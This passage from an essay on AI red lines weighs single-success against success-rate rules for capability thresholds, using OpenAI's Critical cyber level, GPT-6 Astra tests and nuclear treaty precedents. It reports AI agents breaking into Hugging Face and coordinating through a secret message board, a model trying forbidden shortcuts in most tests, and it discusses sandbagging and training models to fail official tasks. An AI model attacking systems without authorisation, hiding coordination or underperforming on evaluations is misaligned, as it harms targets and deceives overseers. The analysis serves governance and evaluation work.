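Its later statements only partly answer the question. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, but gave no level for the prototype. In September the company called a different model, GPT-6 Astra, its first to reach Critical. Taken literally, this means the prototype had not reached Critical, but neither statement makes clear whether OpenAI found it below the threshold or never classified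 a model it did not intend to release.

Nolan reports that the framework requires a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A ruling on whether the prototype reached that level would show whether OpenAI had been developing a Critical model without the protections it had promised. It would hardly change what happens to the prototype, which OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted by late July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

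An earlier dispute was also about the framework's wording. In February, outside experts said that OpenAI had skipped required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which this model had not demonstrated. After July, Johnston argued that the models involved clearly had such autonomy. One long independent operation is good evidence that a model can work alone for that long, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so.

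### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, and it paused the parts of its work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than an existence claim, because it does not require the model to have succeeded even once. On 1 September OpenAI said that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

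The highest published score comes from ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets five attempts at each flaw. It earns full credit if any attempt lets it run code of its choice, and partial credit for partial successes. Astra scored 100%.

A perfect score under this rule does not require a perfect model. If Astra had the same success rate *p* on every flaw, and attempts were independent, its chance of full credit on all 41 would be

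[1 − (1 − *p*)^5]^41.

That chance is about one half at a success rate of 56%, and 5% at a rate of about 41%. The score is therefore strong evidence against a very low success rate, but it doesn't show that Astra succeeds nearly every time.

It is also weak evidence for the zero-day condition. The flaws were already public, and the model was given descriptions of them and their fixes. OpenAI warns that memorization may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another from its training and used that instead.

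OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded at much higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. These two discoveries are more relevant to the threshold than any score on known flaws, because the threshold's definition includes finding unknown ones.

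The most direct evidence came from tests run by experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. These results address Johnston's doubt about severity because they include the deep control he thought the threshold might require.

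Whether the affected systems count as "many" is less clear. The September announcement names one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, but a flaw in V8 can affect every product that uses it, so the number of systems depends on whether one counts programs or installations. OpenAI's plainer restatement of the threshold keeps "many well-protected systems" but omits "all severity levels".

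Outside testing suggests that Astra's ability has limits. Irregular tested it on a set of real software and devices and found that it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level, Elite. Astra solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once. An existence claim can still be true despite the failures, but a claim of broad success against hardened targets is harder to reconcile with them.

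Astra's designation also concerns what it can do, and it behaved better in testing than the lower-rated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI modelled a test on the July incident, with tempting but forbidden shortcuts. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did, so a threshold based on unprompted behaviour would have given Sol the higher rating. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to attack such a target for a different experiment, some of its attacks succeeded.

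### Whether OpenAI has changed the definition

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards throughout training and to suit more capable models. It gave no date and did not say whether the definition of Critical would change. In September, the company judged Astra by the existing definition, which was still in the model's system card after revisions on 29 September.

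NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* reported that OpenAI later rewrote another document, the Model Spec. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave and doesn't set capability thresholds.

A new definition would not resolve the argument about July unless OpenAI also applied the old one. If the new text dropped "all severity levels", for example, the prototype might meet the new definition without having met the one in force when the break-in happened.

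### Verdicts on the Critical level

The same three rules give much less definite answers here, because OpenAI has published successes without the number of attempts behind most of them.

| Rule | The July models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ever | Crossed under the novel-attack condition, if Hugging Face was a hardened target and the strategy was new | Crossed, by OpenAI's own finding |
| Majority of runs | No verdict | No verdict for hardened targets |
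| Attempt budget | No verdict without a success rate and a budget | All 41 known flaws within five attempts each, but no verdict for unknown flaws |

Under an "ever" rule, whether the July break-in crossed the threshold depends on what "hardened" and "novel" mean, much as the self-replication claim depends on what counts as a replica. Under the other two rules, it also depends on how many comparable campaigns there were. If the break-in was the only one, the 95% interval for the success rate is 2.5% to 100%. If it was the only success in 100 campaigns, the interval is about 0.03% to 5.4%.

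Counting each agent as a separate try would not solve the problem, because the agents' results depended on one another. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the agents used a secret message board to coordinate the attack, so the natural unit is the whole campaign. To estimate a rate, OpenAI would have to give fresh groups of agents the same goal in isolated copies of a defended network and report how many groups got in, with what token limit and how much time.

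The missing figures for Astra are more ordinary. OpenAI could report how many hardened systems its experts chose before testing began, how many attempts the model made on each, and how many of those attempts produced a working attack. If the experts chose two systems and Astra broke into both, "many" is doubtful. If they chose 50 and it broke into 30, most readers would accept "many", even if each success took 100 attempts.

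## Which claim a red line should use

Qwen and Llama both crossed the self-replication red line if one success is enough, but only Qwen crossed it if most runs must succeed. Whoever draws a red line therefore has to decide before testing starts whether a breach means one valid success (an existence rule) or success in at least a stated share of runs (a rate rule).

### The case for counting a single success

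The argument for an existence rule has four premises:

1. Some harms, such as a pandemic, are irreversible, so one occurrence is too many.
2. If a model has produced a dangerous result in a test, someone could get it to produce that result again elsewhere.
3. A red line has to be simple enough for governments and the public to understand, and "never" is simpler than a percentage.
4. One valid success proves that the model can produce the result, while no number of failures proves that it can't.

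The first premise is hard to dispute, but it concerns real-world harm, and a success in a test harms nobody. An attacker would still need a motive, materials and a way past the target's defences. Supporters of the rule can reply that a red line should take effect before those obstacles are the only protection left. This reply is convincing for attack code, which works on a real server much as it does on a simulated one, but less so for written laboratory instructions, which someone still has to carry out.

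The second premise is true of any model with a success rate above zero, even one that succeeds once in a billion attempts. Whether anyone could realistically repeat the result depends on how many attempts they can make, and the rule does not include that number.

An existence rule's simplicity helps in a negotiation, since states could argue for years over whether to set a rate threshold at 5% or 10%. But an existence rule still has to define the forbidden result. The dispute over OpenAI's Critical level, for example, was about words such as "hardened" and "novel" rather than a percentage.

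The fourth premise is the best part of the argument, and it also means that tests need fewer runs. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs, testers will see the first success after 3.3 runs on average and can stop there. Estimating the same rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 runs.

### The case for requiring a rate

Supporters of a rate rule can argue from three premises:

1. A finding of breach may force a developer to stop work on a model, so it should not depend on a fluke or a grading error.
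2. A second laboratory that repeats the test should reach the same verdict.
3. Regulators have to compare models tested in different places and years, so the measure should not depend on the number of runs.

The next table compares two rules for a ten-run test:

| True success rate | At least 1 success | At least 5 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 65% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 97% | 15% |
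| 50% | 99.9% | 62% |

*Chance that the test finds a breach.*

The rate rule protects much better against grading errors. If the grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, a model that can't do the task at all would breach the existence rule in 10% of tests, but the rate rule in only about one test in 40 million. However, a regulator could get most of this protection by requiring two successes instead of five, which would reduce false findings to 0.4% of tests. Carefully checking a single success might be just as effective.

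The second premise supports the rate rule less than it seems to. If the rule requires success in at least half of the runs, a model with a 50% success rate meets it in 62% of ten-run tests, so two laboratories would reach the same verdict only 53% of the time. Any rule gives unstable verdicts on models close to its limit. With a rate rule, though, more runs narrow the range of models affected. A model with a 60% success rate meets the same requirement in 83% of ten-run tests and 98% of hundred-run tests.

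Comparisons between models also need the same tasks, tools and token limits. When these match, success rates from 20 runs and from 200 runs estimate the same quantity, though the rate from 200 is more precise. "Succeeded at least once" isn't comparable in this way, because a model that succeeds only sometimes is more likely to do so at least once in 200 runs than in 20.

The main objection to a majority rule is that it ignores retries. In the table, a model with a 30% success rate produces no finding 85% of the time, yet an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Supporters could lower the required rate to, say, 5%, which would catch this model. But they would then have to justify choosing 5% over 1% or 20%, and the right figure depends on the attacker.

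### How testing effort changes the verdict

A related problem with an existence rule is that its result depends on how many runs a laboratory makes. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.1% of runs. A laboratory that makes 100 runs will find a success about 10% of the time, while one that makes 10,000 runs will almost always find one. Under the rule "a breach occurs if the model ever succeeds", the first laboratory would usually clear the model and the second would report a breach.

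Searching many prompts has the same effect. If testers run 1,000 prompts ten times each, they have made 10,000 attempts. If they report only the prompt that worked, a reader would see one success in ten runs and greatly overestimate the model's success rate.

This kind of search can also mislead testers who use a rate rule. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time under each of 100 set-ups, and testers make ten runs with each. Any one set-up has a 0.2% chance of producing five or more successes, but there is a 15% chance that at least one of the 100 will. Testers can avoid this error by using the first set of runs only to pick the best set-up, then measuring its success rate with fresh runs.

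Defenders of the existence rule could answer that attackers also search, so the more thorough laboratory has found a danger that the other missed. This holds if attackers can make 10,000 attempts. If they can make only 20, a model with a 0.1% success rate gives them about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. The line should therefore depend on the attacker's resources, with the amount of testing affecting only how certain the verdict is.

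### A rule based on the attacker's attempts

Both quantities can go into a single rule. A model breaches the line if, under stated elicitation, the chance of at least one success in *m* attempts exceeds *q*:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m* > *q*.

This is equivalent to requiring *p* to exceed *p*_min, the smallest dangerous success rate for that attempt budget. The majority rule is the special case where *m* is 1 and *q* is 50%. As *m* grows without limit, the rule approaches requiring only that success be possible. The combined rule is therefore a rate rule whose required rate comes from an existence claim about what an attacker could achieve.

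Testers don't know *p* exactly, so the rule also needs a standard of proof. A cautious standard is to declare a breach only if the whole 95% interval for *p* is above *p*_min, and to declare the model within the line only if the whole interval is below *p*_min. If the interval includes *p*_min, the result is undecided.

The laboratory's three successes in ten runs give an interval of 6.7% to 65%. At the lower end, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. The verdict depends on *m* and *q*:

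| Attempts, *m* | Permitted chance, *q* | *p*_min | Verdict on 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 2.3% | Breach |
| 10 | 50% | 6.70% | Undecided (lower limit 6.67%) |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Undecided |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | Within the line |

The second row shows why the rule has to state its standard of proof exactly. If the rule allowed a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach instead of 2.5%, the lower limit would be 8.7%, and the same ten runs would prove a breach.

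The rule can also be turned round to give the smallest attempt budget at which a result proves a breach:

| Successes in 10 runs | Lower limit on *p* | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 4 | 42 | 274 | 910 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1 | 5 | 28 | 91 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 1 | 2 | 11 | 34 |
| 5 | 19% | 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

If a harm is so grave that regulators will accept only a 1% chance of it (*q* = 1%), one success in ten runs proves a breach if an attacker can make just four attempts. The combined rule then gives nearly the same verdicts as an existence rule, which explains why "once is too many" sounds right for pandemics. The two rules differ when a success took many runs to find. With the same *q*, one success in 1,000 runs proves a breach only if the attacker can make about 400 attempts.

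The rule inherits the assumptions behind *p*_min, namely that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success.

An existence rule is better for the red lines that prohibit conduct rather than capability. A government that bans handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system has no reason to ask in what share of cases an official did so. A ban on real attacks without human authorisation doesn't need an attempt budget either, because a real attack is itself the harm. An attempt budget is useful when a test result stands in for harm that hasn't yet happened.

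### Proving a breach and proving safety

Consider a line at *m* = 100 and *q* = 90%, where *p*_min is 2.3%. The possible verdicts depend on how many runs the testers make:

| Runs | Successes that show the model is within the line | Undecided | Successes that show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None possible | 0 to 1 | 2 or more |
| 100 | None possible | 0 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 1,000 | 0 to 13 | 14 to 32 | 33 or more |

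Ten runs can prove that a model crossed this line, but neither ten runs nor a hundred can prove that it didn't. A hundred runs do detect breaches much better. A model with a 10% success rate, well over the line, gets two or more successes in 26% of ten-run tests and seven or more in 88% of hundred-run tests. With more runs, the verdict converges on the correct answer for that *m* and *q*, whereas under an "ever" rule almost every model would eventually be in breach.

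The burden of proof matters in the undecided cases. A developer whose model had no successes in ten runs may release it if a regulator has to prove a breach, but needs more evidence if the developer has to prove safety. The essay on the OECD's website puts the burden on developers, who would have to demonstrate compliance in advance. It also proposes a small grey area around each red line, and the table gives an idea of how many runs that would take.

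Stricter lines cost much more to test. If attackers can make 1,000 attempts and *q* is 50%, *p*_min is 0.069%. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 4,300 failures in a row. At the prices Irregular paid for its two hacking challenges, that would cost about $16,000 for the cheaper challenge and $174,000 for the other. A large developer could afford either for one task, but perhaps not for hundreds of tasks and every new model.

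Such a strict test would also fail many acceptable models. A model whose true success rate is a tenth of *p*_min has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 4,300 runs. The rule should therefore allow testers to continue after a success. One success in about 6,800 runs would give the same confidence as no successes in 4,300. The rule must set in advance how far testers may extend the test, because testers who can stop whenever the results look good will make more errors than the 95% figure implies.

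The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer tries to elicit the capability. A developer that benefits from undecided results has a reason to make few runs. One that must prove safety will make many, but has a reason to use weak prompts and tools, which would produce thousands of failures with little effort. Placing the burden on the developer therefore works only if someone else controls or checks the elicitation.

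For grave and irreversible harms, the developer should bear the burden of proof. It has the model, the computing time and the most to gain from release, and a wrongly delayed release is easier to correct than a catastrophe. But requiring proof of safety for every task at every budget would prohibit most models because the testing would cost too much. When developers can't do the required number of runs, they will need other evidence, such as failed attacks by experts.

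### How nuclear treaties treated a single breach

Nuclear test bans offer precedents for both an absolute rule and a tolerant one. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, each state undertakes not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (Department of Justice Canada). President Clinton called this an "absolute prohibition" when he sent the treaty to the Senate (US Congress). The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists the treaty as not in force.

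Because the treaty bans "any" nuclear explosion, a single one violates it, but states can still disagree about whether one took place. In 2019, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia had conducted tests that "created nuclear yield". The Arms Control Association called the statement vague and a significant shift from other recent US assessments. It also wanted the treaty's members to reaffirm that the ban covers explosions of any yield.

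The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The official text, in the White House release *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), sets the limit with no allowance for error and requires the parties to consult each other as necessary.

The two governments recorded an allowance in a separate understanding, because designers could not predict a weapon's yield exactly. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the wording: "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation". Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either party could request consultations. The United States added that it would review each one to make sure it was not part of a general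 attempt to exceed the limit. Diplomats came to call the allowance the "whoops" clause, according to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993).

The understanding separates a breach from a violation, and an AI red line could do the same. One unexpected success in a test could lead to an investigation without immediately leading to a penalty. An occasional excess in a nuclear test did little harm, because a test of 155 kilotons was hardly more dangerous than one of 150. The same tolerance would make sense for AI results in a simulated network but not for real attacks.

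The treaty's history also shows how measurement errors can turn into accusations. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using the relation

*M* = *A* + *B* log *Y* + bias correction,

where *M* is the measured magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants derived from earlier tests. The correction is necessary because hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens the waves. A Soviet explosion of the same size produced a larger signal, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimated it. Van der Vink and Paine give the example of an American test in Alaska in 1965, which had an announced yield of 80 kilotons. The Nevada formula put it at 300.

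Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine found that these estimates all fell within the scatter expected if the true yields were at or below the limit. For a test exactly at the limit, about half of unbiased estimates would be too high. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" to a failure to allow for differences between the test sites.

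US officials applied different standards of proof to this treaty. At a hearing in July 1977, Under Secretary of State Philip Habib said that the government could not be absolutely certain about tests near the limit, but he judged from the "weight of the evidence" that the Soviet Union had respected it (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties*, 1977). A decade later, President Reagan wrote that the Soviet Union had "likely violated" the treaty (US State Department, *National Security Decision Directive 260*). Neither phrase specifies a probability. The two judgments could differ without contradicting each other, since there had been more tests by the time of the second, but a stated standard would have made them easier to compare.

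More measurements would not have removed the bias, just as more runs don't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. The treaty's protocol required each side to disclose the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, so that the other side could calibrate its instruments. The exchange did not happen until 1988 because the United States delayed ratification. Evaluators could calibrate an AI capability test by running it on one model known to have the capability and another known to lack it, and publishing how often each passed.

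### Warning levels below the line

A single success is more useful as a trigger for further testing than as proof of a breach. Suppose the line is again set at *m* = 100 and *q* = 90%, and a laboratory first makes 30 runs. If the model succeeds in any of them, the laboratory informs the regulator, checks the success and makes 100 new runs under the same conditions. Seven or more successes in these new runs count as a breach.

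A model with a 10% success rate would trigger the alarm 96% of the time, and the laboratory would then find a breach in 85% of all tests. A model with a 1% success rate, which is below the line, would trigger the alarm 26% of the time, but the laboratory would almost never find it in breach. This procedure keeps the speed of an existence rule, and most false alarms require only 100 extra runs.

A warning level can also use a larger budget of attempts than the red line. If the line is set for 100 attempts, a warning level set for 1,000 would be reached at about a tenth of the success rate. That gives the developer time to prepare safeguards and leaves a margin in case attackers are better at elicitation than the testers. Anthropic's original rule of one success in ten tries had a similar purpose.

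The danger of warning levels is that nothing happens when a model passes one. The 1974 understanding limited tolerance to one or two breaches a year. A red line could likewise set a deadline for the fresh runs and treat the model as over the line if the developer misses that deadline.

### Who should choose the numbers

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a survey of 166 experts in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds together, rather than AI companies or governments alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, that governments can enforce and that allow for uncertainty. They disagreed about how many levels there should be and how to justify specific ones. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so its results can't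 show how many experts would prefer another approach.

Different groups could help set the two values in the combined rule. The permitted chance *q* is a political judgment about how much risk the public should bear, and developers have no special authority to make it. The attempt budget *m* is mostly a question of fact. Security agencies know something about attackers' resources, developers know how many queries a user can make before anyone notices, and independent testers can measure what an attempt costs.

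A developer's own estimate of *m* deserves suspicion because it affects the verdict. Reducing *m* from 1,000 to 100 raises the permitted success rate about tenfold. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed were worried about such conflicts of interest, including that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

The survey defined a red line as a threshold of unacceptable capabilities "regardless of mitigations", while noting that the term has no universally accepted definition. If regulators adopt this definition, the value of *m* can't depend on the developer closing suspicious accounts, because that is a mitigation. It has to reflect what someone with a stolen copy of the model could do, limited mainly by money and time.

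Regulators could write the budget in money instead of attempts. If an attacker has $1,000 and an attempt costs $10, *m* is 100, and if the price falls to $1, *m* becomes 1,000 without any new negotiation. A model could then lose its clearance without changing. For example, one success in 1,000 runs gives an upper limit of 0.56% on the success rate. This is below the *p*_min of 0.69% for 100 attempts at *q* = 50%, so the model is within the line. At 1,000 attempts, *p*_min is 0.069%, and the same result is inconclusive. Developers would dislike this uncertainty, but cheaper attempts do increase the danger.

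### How people could game each rule

Under an existence rule, a developer can cheat most easily by testing very little. It could also make several sets of runs and report only one with no successes. If a model has a 10% success rate, a set of ten runs has a 35% chance of containing no success, but with five such sets, the chance that at least one contains no success is 88%. A rival or a critic could cheat in the other direction by making an enormous number of runs, or by using a careless grader, until something counts as a success.

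A rate rule gives developers an incentive to add tasks that their models will fail. Suppose a model succeeds every time on ten dangerous tasks. Adding 15 tasks that no model can do lowers its average to 40%, below a majority threshold, without making it any less dangerous. Counting refusals as failures also lowers the average misleadingly if a jailbreak would remove the refusals. Reporting results for each task, with refusals listed separately, would expose both problems.

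Under the combined rule, a developer could understate the risk by measuring the success rate in short runs but setting *m* as if every run were long. In AISI's illustration, an attacker with the budget for one long run could make 25 short ones instead, with a 72% chance of at least one success. With *m* set at 1, the developer would report a chance of 5%. To prevent this, the rule should fix the attacker's total budget and require testers to look for the most dangerous way of using it.

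Every rule is vulnerable to weak elicitation and to sandbagging, in which a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. In either case, failures are very weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, but a valid success is still good evidence that it has it. This is a good reason to let outside researchers submit their own successes, provided they also disclose how many attempts they made.

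One challenge Schuett and colleagues asked about was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. A developer could train a model to fail the official tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. Keeping the tasks secret and replacing them regularly makes that harder. Publishing the number of runs, the scoring method and the stopping rule in advance prevents most of the statistical tricks, and the tasks can still stay secret.

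### What red-line proposals require as proof

In December 2025, 76 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society discussed possible red lines at a closed session in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the session and presents their ideas as having notable support, not as a consensus.

The proposals contain both kinds of claim. Under one, publicly deployed advanced systems "must not be able to" generate child sexual abuse material, which is an existence claim if read literally. Another would bar a system from release if it can shift beliefs, or create emotional attachments, on a scale that threatens the autonomy of "a large proportion of users". This is a rate claim, measured over people instead of runs, but the proposal doesn't define "large".

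Participants suggested testing whether a system has crossed the line on manipulation with controlled studies that compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working by itself. The line would be breached if AI raised performance by more than an acceptable amount. This is a rate rule about a difference, and testing it requires large samples. If 10% of people succeed alone and 20% succeed with a model's help, a study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

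Some participants distrusted such demands for numbers. Psychological harm varies between people and often appears late, and they argued that waiting for "quantifiable evidence" could mean nobody ever acts. The objection is good when the regulator has to prove harm, but much weaker when the developer has to prove safety, because missing evidence then delays the release instead of the regulation. It also matters less for cyberattacks, where a tester can usually see within hours whether a run succeeded.

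Participants also acknowledged that any limit on AI systems that improve other AI systems would look arbitrary, since the process is continuous and has already begun. They proposed automatic restrictions triggered at particular levels of capability, but left the levels "yet to be defined". An attempt budget doesn't solve this problem, because the concern is the speed of progress and no single event counts as a success.

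One proposal from the session, aimed at loss-of-control risks, was that developers make tamper-proof cryptographic commitments about a system's capabilities and limits before deploying it, so that nobody could revise the record afterwards. A developer could use the same method for a test plan by publishing a digital fingerprint of the tasks, the number of runs and the scoring rule before testing, then revealing the plan once the results are in. Anyone could then check that the developer had decided how to count successes before seeing the results.

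The participants also wanted regulators to hold companies to the limits in their own safety policies. That would be quicker than negotiating new limits, but a regulator would first have to settle what those policies mean by "can" and "could". The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves the same question to later talks.
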